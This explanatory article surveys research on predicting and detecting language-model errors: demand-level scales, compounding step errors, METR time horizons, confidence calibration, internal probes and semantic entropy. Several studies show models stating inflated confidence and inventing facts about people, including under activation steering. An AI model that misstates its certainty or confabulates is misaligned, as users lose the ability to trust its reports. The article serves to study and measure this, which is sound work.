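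Zhou and colleagues developed a method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), that describes questions and models on the same scales. They first wrote 18 scoring guides (rubrics). Eleven cover skills such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two cover volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or web pages.

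Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more", with three example questions for each level. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess. A four-option multiple-choice question scores 75%, since a random guess is wrong three times out of four.

GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

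Next, the researchers ran 15 models on all the questions. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% right and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of right answers at every demand level. A physics question may also need difficult logic, which would blur the result for physics, so at each level they kept only the questions whose other demands were no higher. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. In its simplest form, the curve is:

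P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − demand)))

The number a sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. A model's ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, because the exponent is zero when ability equals demand. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a were 1.5 (an invented value), it would have a 97% chance of answering correctly at level 2, 61% at level 4 and 26% at level 5.

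The 18 abilities make up a model's profile. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were much better in reasoning models, including some small ones. A small reasoning model may therefore reason well about a subject it knows little about, while a large model that answers directly may know a subject well but reason poorly about it.

### Rating a question by hand

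In the preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a logic puzzle as an example. Reworded slightly, the question is what follows about A and E if all A are B, some B are C, no C is D, and every D is E. Nothing follows, because the four statements are consistent both with every A being an E and with no A being an E.

Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. The other levels below are rough estimates based on short descriptions of the scales.

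| Demand | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | four linked statements that lead to no conclusion |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | the puzzle has no people in it |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | no numbers |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 1 or 2 | in logic, "some" means "at least one" |
| All other knowledge | 0 | the letters stand for nothing in particular |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | short, plain sentences |
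| Atypicality | 1 or 2 | textbooks contain many similar puzzles |
| Volume | 1 | a practised person needs a minute or two |

Logic is by far the puzzle's greatest demand. The small DeepSeek model in the earlier table has a logical ability of 4.3, so its chance of solving the puzzle should be slightly better than even. "Where was Dante born?" would require no logic and perhaps level 2 on the social science scale, which includes history and literature. More training text about Dante would make a model more reliable on that question but would not help it solve the puzzle.

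The form of a question also affects how often a model answers correctly. If the puzzle came with four possible answers, the logic would be just as hard, but a model that couldn't follow it would still be right a quarter of the time by guessing.

### Predicting success before a model answers

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether demand levels can predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, a program that averages the results of many simple decision trees. The forest uses a question's 18 demand levels and its guessing score to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. It doesn't use the model's answer, so a user could in principle get the estimate before asking the question.

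They tested the predictor under three conditions. In the easiest, it had trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, they held back whole tasks from training, and in the third, whole benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict success from the text of the question. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
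|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| ECE, demand levels | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| AUROC, question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predicted success as well as the question text did on familiar tasks, and better on new ones. A third predictor, which used a simple numerical summary of the words in the question, fell to an AUROC of 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than chance. It had probably learned from the training questions which topics the model was good at, and this didn't carry over to the new benchmarks.

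The ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting the model's average score, like the constant 80% in the worked example, would do about as well on familiar tasks. The AUROC is more impressive, partly because it held up fairly well on unfamiliar questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is close to the AUROC scores for these two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. If the 88% comes from those scores, it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

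The averages also hide a weakness that matters more for newer models. The predictor's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues think the main reasons are gaps in the range of training questions and a shortage of very hard ones. The best models still got many level 5 questions right, so the predictor had few examples of demands they couldn't meet. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so the same questions would probably provide even less information about where they fail.

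A model's success also depends on its propensities, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering questions beyond its knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) combines these with ability in a formula for predicting success. More ability never hurts in this formula, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A model that answers too readily will give false answers, and one that is too cautious will decline questions it could have got right. When the researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other, abilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. This fits the SimpleQA results described earlier, where GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar knowledge but very different error rates.

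### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, every step must be right, and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, regardless of how the earlier steps went. The chance that the model gets the whole task right is then pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

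A model that makes one mistake in a hundred steps looks excellent on short questions, but will fail a 100-step task more than half the time. To have a 90% chance of completing the task, it would need to make only about one mistake in a thousand steps.

Zhou and colleagues give a simple example of the same effect in test design. An exercise with ten easy additions, marked correct only if every answer is correct, is harder than a single addition, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A low score on it would make the model seem worse at adding than it is, so they rate volume separately from reasoning.

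An error does more damage when the rest of the answer depends on it. A biography with 50 separate claims, each 99% likely to be true, has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. But it contains only half an error on average, and a reader who needs just one of the claims has a 99% chance of getting a true one. In a 50-step calculation where each step uses the result of the last, a single error will usually make the final answer wrong.

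Steps in a real task are rarely independent, and assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate reliability, depending on how they are related. It underestimates reliability when a model can correct its own mistakes. If a model errs in 1% of steps but corrects half of those errors, only 0.5% of steps cause a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 61%. A program that runs its own code and reads the error messages can correct itself far more easily than a chatbot that writes an essay in one pass.

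Accuracy per step also varies between tasks. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 98.1% in the other half, perhaps because it knows one programming language better. The average is still 99%, but over 100 steps it completes about 90% of the first kind of task and 15% of the second, or 53% overall. The simple formula, which applies the average to every step, predicts 37%. It underestimates the overall rate and doesn't show that only the first kind of task is fairly safe.

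An early mistake can lead to others, as when a model confuses two people with the same name and then gives the wrong career, spouse and date of death. This makes the answer much worse, but it doesn't change the chance of a perfect answer, which was already lost with the first mistake. Exactly, the chance of a perfect answer is:

P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × P(step 3 right | steps 1 and 2 right) × …

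So pⁿ is still correct if each step has the same chance of being right whenever all the earlier steps were right. It is too high if later steps are harder even after a perfect start, for example because the model has to keep track of more earlier results.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the research organisation updates as it tests new systems, provides data on longer tasks. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take, or has experts estimate the time. It then has AI agents, which are models with tools such as a code editor, attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty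 of the tasks rather than the agent's own working time, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so tasks have to be roughly ten times shorter for the model to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time.

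If the chance of error per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 80% chance of completing about 22 steps without error and a 50% chance of completing about 69. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. The actual gap between the two horizons is much wider because the time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones easily.

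METR estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate is therefore mostly an average of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. A user with a two-hour task would learn more from knowing which group it belongs to than from the average.

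The 80% horizon also depends heavily on the curve that the researchers fit to the results. METR uses the same S-shaped curve as ADeLe, with the logarithm of human working time as the demand, and this leads to:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A value of about 0.6 fits the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes fails very short tasks, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve flatter. When METR's analysts changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved the model's results.

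Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters more. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR's confidence intervals, which allow for the choice of tasks, often range from half the estimate to double it. The set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

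Many uses require much more than 80% reliability. With β at 0.6, the formula would put the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 20 seconds. This is an extrapolation, and it mainly shows how much occasional failures on easy tasks affect the horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

Everyday work is also messier than these tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task here is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code.

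### Confidence on hard and easy tasks

Readers could use a model's stated confidence to spot demanding tasks if it fell as quickly as the model's accuracy on them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with LifeEval, a set of questions in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. It then states the probability that its guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the real probability for any guess.

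In LifeEval, a question's difficulty comes from life tables and doesn't depend on the models' answers. If researchers instead called a question "hard" because models got it wrong, models would look overconfident on hard questions almost by definition.

| Required precision | Mean stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

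Averaged over 11 models, stated confidence was about 25 percentage points too high at the hardest level and 11 points too low at the easiest. The actual probability of a correct answer rose by 82 points from the hardest level to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Lack of knowledge about lifespans doesn't explain this. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models were right between 53.0% and 54.5% of the time. Their estimates of how long people live were roughly accurate, but they didn't lower their confidence by the right amount when the target was narrower.

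Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and so changes too little as difficulty changes. It is then too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. For every 10-point drop in the best possible score, overconfidence grew by an average of 7.3 points in the six ordinary chat models, but only 1.7 points in the five reasoning models. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence therefore hardly changed with difficulty. All 11 models have since had successors, so the averages in the table probably overstate the problem for current reasoning models, at least on questions like these.

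Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern on more ordinary questions than LifeEval's. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The logic puzzle result is based on only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers excluded any that a model had failed to answer in a usable form.

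Some models are also overconfident on ordinary tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several ways of asking models to assess themselves. It reports that average confidence on standard tasks exceeded accuracy in 11 of 12 models, by as much as 41 percentage points in one small model. For 11 of the 12, estimates of success based on the model's rating of its own ability were closer to its actual accuracy than estimates based on its confidence.

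A reader should therefore trust a model's "90% sure" less on a demanding question than on a simple one. This works only if the reader can tell which questions are demanding for the model.

### Why human intuition about difficulty misleads

People usually judge a task's difficulty by how hard they or other people would find it. Exam designers do something similar when they use classical test theory, which measures how easy a question is by the share of a particular group who get it right (*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, 2026). If only 10% of school leavers can answer a question, it is hard for them, but this doesn't show how hard it is for a language model.

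An exam that takes a student months of preparation can be easy for a model that has trained on thousands of similar questions. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o, an older model, got 98.3% right on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 95.6% on questions from two exams for graduate study. It got only 43.0% right on TruthQuest, a set of puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high SAT score partly to familiarity, since similar questions are common in books and on the web.

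An AI model that can solve hard problems may still fail at easy ones. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues noted that models could solve extremely hard university problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. Michael and colleagues likewise cite SimpleBench, a 2024 set of everyday puzzles on which people without special training did better than the leading models of the time. A user who sees a chatbot solve a competition problem in mathematics may nevertheless trust its addition, because that inference makes sense with people. Someone who can solve such problems can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, since people learn arithmetic first and use it constantly.

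Lists of such weaknesses go out of date quickly. In *Confidence Bench*, described earlier, nearly all the models did well on the calculations. A user who learned in 2024 that chatbots can't do sums would now distrust many correct answers, and might not think to check the answer to a question about a marble in an upturned mug.

Length can also make a simple task unreliable. Copying 300 figures from one table to another seems easy, so a user may not think to check the result. But if a model copies each figure correctly 99.5% of the time, it has only a 22% chance of copying all 300 without an error.

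Success in one field is also weak evidence of success in another. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even with only a hundredfold difference, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about seven minutes in another field. A user who had watched it write a working program would have little reason to suspect the gap.

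## Signals of correctness inside the model

When a chatbot gives a date of birth, the computer running it also holds the probability the model gave to each word and the model's hidden activity, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to those probabilities. The reader sees neither. In tests, mostly on small or old models, both have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence percentages that models state.

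### How a model computes word probabilities

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 94%, 5% and 2%. If the first score were 2.2 instead of 5, the probabilities would be about 47%, 39% and 14%. The first token is the most likely in both cases, so the reader will often see the same word whether its probability is 94% or 47%.

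A low probability doesn't always mean doubt about the facts, since a model can phrase the same answer in several ways, as in the earlier "Paris" example. A high average probability can also hide doubt about a fact when the other words are easy to predict. For example, a ten-token sentence might give an obscure person's birthday, with eight tokens at 99% probability, the month a guess among 12 and the day a guess among 31. The average probability per token is 80%, but the chance that the date is right is about 0.3%. A program that uses word probabilities to flag doubtful answers therefore has to find the words that state the fact.

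Written reasoning makes it harder to judge whether an answer is correct from the probability the model gives it. If a model's working ends in 42, the model will almost certainly give 42 as its final answer, even if the working contains a mistake. This may be why Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the probability of the final answer was a very poor guide to correctness on competition mathematics. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.68 and 0.75.

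### Word probability compared with stated confidence

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of phrasing. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

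The stated numbers were nearly useless for most models. Typical values ran from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5 and varied little between answers. The probability of the letter had a higher AUROC for all nine models, five of which are shown in the table. For each model, the researchers also found the cut-off in letter probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

| | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right above the cut-off | Right below the cut-off |
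|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The published rates imply that about 28% of GPT-4o's answers, including 87% of its errors, fell below its cut-off. A doctor who checked only those answers would miss errors in about 1.4% of all questions. That figure is probably a little optimistic, since a cut-off chosen to fit one set of questions usually does slightly worse on another.

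The probabilities can't be read as the chance that an answer is right, though. GPT-4o's cut-off was 100% after rounding, so an answer with a letter probability of 99% fell in the doubtful group, where only 66% of answers were right. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that post-training makes such probabilities less well calibrated.

The ranking was less dependable on other exams. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC of letter probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, not far above chance. A hospital that had tested either model on the American exam would have trusted the signal too much. The study also can't show how well word probabilities work on answers written in sentences, where phrasing matters.

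### How researchers train a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, for every token, and the last layer's list produces the scores for the next token. A probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

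score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

P(answer is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here the h values are the model's activity, and the weights w and the constant b come from training the probe. Researchers ask the model many questions, save its activity at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right or wrong against an answer key. They then adjust the probe's weights, without changing the language model, until the probe's output matches the marks as closely as possible. Finally, they test the probe on questions not used in training.

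Cacioli trained probes this way in the study where he taught Gemma 3 4B to report its own consistency. He fitted six probes on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe read the activity at one of three layers, either just before the answer or at its last token. On the test questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, while the spread of the probabilities for the first token reached 0.701. The probes ranged from 0.619 (the first layer) to 0.837 (a middle layer, at the end of the answer). The best of six results probably overstates performance slightly, but Cacioli's main probe, which read the last layer, still reached 0.805.

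### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar studied the geometry of a model's activity to find out why the model doesn't state its chance of success if a probe can read it from that activity. We can picture a probe's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list that represents the activity. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

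One probe, trained on a model's internal activity from a prompt that didn't mention confidence, predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

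Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions normally have a cosine near zero. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that stated confidence doesn't depend on the accuracy signal, but doesn't prove it. If two numbers in the model's activity always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second, yet their outputs are identical. To guard against such shared structure, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property and found them about as far apart as random sets.

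Comparing outputs is a more direct check. In the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals they measured (probe readings and agreement between sampled answers). The two studies used different methods but point to the same gap.

The geometry also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions by subtracting the average activity for low values from the average for high ones. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was as high as 0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine was as low as −0.63, so activity linked to higher stated confidence was linked to lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not written any reasoning when it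 gave the number. The instruction to solve the problem may be enough to cause the effect.

### Steering stated confidence towards the accuracy signal

Miao and Ungar then tried to make the models' stated confidence match the accuracy probe's readings. They asked each model to rate its confidence under 11 instructions, some of which led to high ratings and some to low ones. For each question, they subtracted the average activity behind low ratings from the average behind high ones, then averaged these differences across questions to get a confidence direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity raised its ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. On mathematics problems, they could move Llama 3.1 8B's mean rating from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

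For each new question, the accuracy probe estimated the chance of success from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. A program then looked up how much steering would, on average, produce a confidence rating equal to that estimate, and applied it while the model rated its confidence. The model solved the problem in a separate run, because steering it while it both solved the problem and rated its confidence made its answers less accurate.

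| ECE on mathematics problems | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This is a large improvement, but all the new information in the steered ratings comes from the probe. A program that can read the probe could print the probe's estimate beside the answer without steering the model. The experiment is more useful for showing that the confidence direction causally affects the model's stated ratings, and that this direction can be moved regardless of whether the model is likely to be right.

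### Features that mark a name as familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside Google's open Gemma 2 models when a question names someone the model has no facts about. They used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that learns to rewrite a model's activity as the sum of a few components, chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these components features, and some respond to one recognisable thing.

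The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. Then they looked for features that were active on nearly all the entities in one group and few in the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and did so for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

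To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the features' strength in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time, and removing that feature's direction made it decline far less often. In one example, the normal model declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. Averaged over many questions, strengthening "known" reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in two larger models.

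Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, some of which copy facts about an entity to the place where the answer will appear. These heads draw less on unknown names than on known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less even on a known name.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model declines to speculate by default. It answers only when something, such as features for known entities, inhibits that default.

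The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact being asked for. The familiar name switches off the default refusal, and the model then answers with little to base it on. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* gives this as a reason models may make up facts about well-known figures yet decline questions about obscure ones. The earlier question about the name of Einstein's landlord in Bern could be an example.

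Researchers can also cause the misfire deliberately. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Claude first declined to answer a question about him, but invented details when the researchers added a familiarity signal to its activity.

Familiarity is therefore evidence that the model recognizes the name, and only indirect evidence that its answer is correct. In the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and the entity-recognition mechanism worked on this wrong fact as it did on correct ones.

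### A circuit that raises stated confidence

A model may give a false answer and then rate its confidence in that answer as high. *Wired for Overconfidence* traces where that rating comes from in two open models with 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the transcript with the right ones and asked for the rating again. In one example, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", and the right answer was "politician".

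The researchers chose cases where the right answer sharply lowered the model's preference for a high rating, then traced which parts of the model caused the drop. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, caused most of it. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components for one set of trivia questions were also in the top ten for two other sets. Cutting 3,000 of the model's roughly 528,000 internal connections removed 79% of its preference for high ratings on the first set.

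The researchers then tried other replacements. Preference dropped by 8.5 points for the right answer, 7.7 for a plausible wrong one such as "priest", and 8.7 for an unrelated one such as "board game". The circuit therefore responds to whether the model gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that models rate an answer higher when the transcript presents it as their own.

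The researchers picked these cases because the right answer lowered the rating, so they were not a random sample. In other cases the right answer raised the rating, and when the researchers traced those, they found a different circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. Stated confidence may therefore have some connection to the truth that the overconfidence circuit often outweighs.

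Weakening the circuit greatly improved calibration. For Llama 3.2 3B on the trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But a standard correction called Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to past ratings and results, reduced it to 0.008 without changing the model's internals. Platt scaling also did better than the best steering in the three other comparisons the study reports. The circuit helps explain overconfidence, but someone with past results can correct the ratings without it.

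### Whether the model "knows" it is wrong

A probe is trained with an answer key, so it will use any pattern in the model's activity that goes with right answers, whether or not the model uses that pattern too. The probe results are therefore consistent with Miao and Ungar's conclusion, but do not establish it. They conclude that poor stated confidence is a failure to read out a signal the model already has, and that the model in this sense "knows" when it is likely to be wrong.

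The subject of the question is one such pattern. In the earlier example with geography and minor historical figures, a probe that detected only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.78, close to the 0.805 of Cacioli's main probe, but within either subject its AUROC would be 0.5. It would appear to recognise errors when it had only learned to distinguish geography questions from questions about historical figures.

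Ghosh and colleagues tested for this by comparing their probes with a program that used only the words of the question. The probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would agree, which is related to correctness but not the same thing. On factual questions, the probes usually became informative in the model's first or second layer, but at that layer they did no better than the word-based program in nine of 11 comparisons. For example, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and questions about obscure entities, the early probe had an AUROC of 0.697 and the word-based program had 0.788.

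The probes did better deeper in the model. The best layer for those same questions reached 0.863, so the activity there contained information that the word-based program had missed. The contrast was clearer on school arithmetic problems, where the wording revealed little. The word-based program scored between 0.495 and 0.627, and the best probes between 0.676 and 0.745. Probes therefore detect partly the kind of question and partly something else.

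The remaining signal could still reflect familiarity rather than truth. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model answered. On ordinary web text, the same feature was active on sentences about things that were unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. A feature like this could help with obscure questions but would probably stay inactive on a falsehood that the training text repeats as fact.

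A probe that reads the model's activity before the answer, as Miao and Ungar's does, can only estimate the chance of success on the question. If the model answers "3 July" once and "15 June" the next time, the probe gives both answers the same estimate. A probe that reads the end of the answer could in principle tell the two answers apart. To show that it does, researchers would have to test it on right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kim and Kang did with stated percentages.

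Known-entity features are better evidence that a model has some information about its own knowledge, because changing them changes whether the model declines to answer. But the model's statements don't reliably reflect these features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

A probe may also fail on subjects it wasn't trained on. Cacioli trained and tested his probes on the same kind of trivia question. Miao and Ungar showed that a confidence direction found on mathematics also shifted ratings on trivia and general knowledge, though only by a few points in Qwen2.5. That doesn't show that an accuracy probe trained on mathematics would recognise errors in history or medicine. A hospital would need to test a probe on its own kind of question before using it.

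### Who can see these signals

Someone using an ordinary chat window normally sees neither word probabilities nor hidden activity.

| | Word probabilities | Hidden activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of a chat window | no | no |
| Programmer using a company's paid interface | only if the company supplies them | no |
| Anyone running an open model | yes | yes |
| The company that runs a closed model | yes | yes |

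Access to word probabilities depends on the company. When Bentegeac and colleagues chose their models in May 2024, OpenAI's programming interface supplied these probabilities, but the interfaces for Claude and Gemini did not, so the researchers had to leave both models out.

Reading a model's hidden activity requires access to the model itself. Outside researchers could study Gemma, Llama and Qwen because their developers had published the models' weights, while the work on Claude came from Anthropic. To train a correctness probe, researchers also need questions with known answers, and they have to repeat the work for each new model because the numbers in one model's activity don't have the same meaning in another's. A company could train a probe for its own chatbot and show the result next to each answer, but users would have to trust the company's tests of the probe.

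## What repeated answers reveal

Most people can't read a model's word probabilities or hidden activity, but they can ask it the same question more than once. In the example at the start, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. If someone kept asking a chatbot for the capital of France, it would almost certainly answer "Paris" every time.

The difference comes from the random draw that picks each token. If a model gives "Paris" 99% of the probability, two separate draws will both be "Paris" about 98% of the time. If it spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates, two draws will match only once in 365 tries. In general:

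P(two answers match) = p₁² + p₂² + …

Repeating a question gives the reader a rough estimate of each possible answer's probability, which the chat window doesn't show.

The answers have to be separate draws, so a user should open a new chat each time. In the same chat, the first answer becomes part of the text the model continues, which probably makes the model more likely to repeat it. The amount of variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which the program divides every token's score by before turning the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities of 47%, 39% and 14% in the earlier three-token example become 88%, 12% and almost zero. When the temperature is close to zero, the program nearly always picks the top token, so even a guess will come out the same almost every time.

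### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this variation into a score. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw might change them. For example, a model may answer a question about the target of the drug sotorasib with "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and the next time with "KRAS G12D". The procedure has four steps:

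1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group. Someone with access to word probabilities can add up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Anyone else can use the group's share of the ten answers.
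4. Compute the entropy, which is −Σ p ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the question is where a minor composer was born, and the ten answers divide in one of these ways:

| Ten answers | −p ln p for each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Leeds, 1 York | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 |
| 4 Leeds, 3 York, 2 Hull, 1 Derby | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 |
| 10 Leeds | 0 | 0 |

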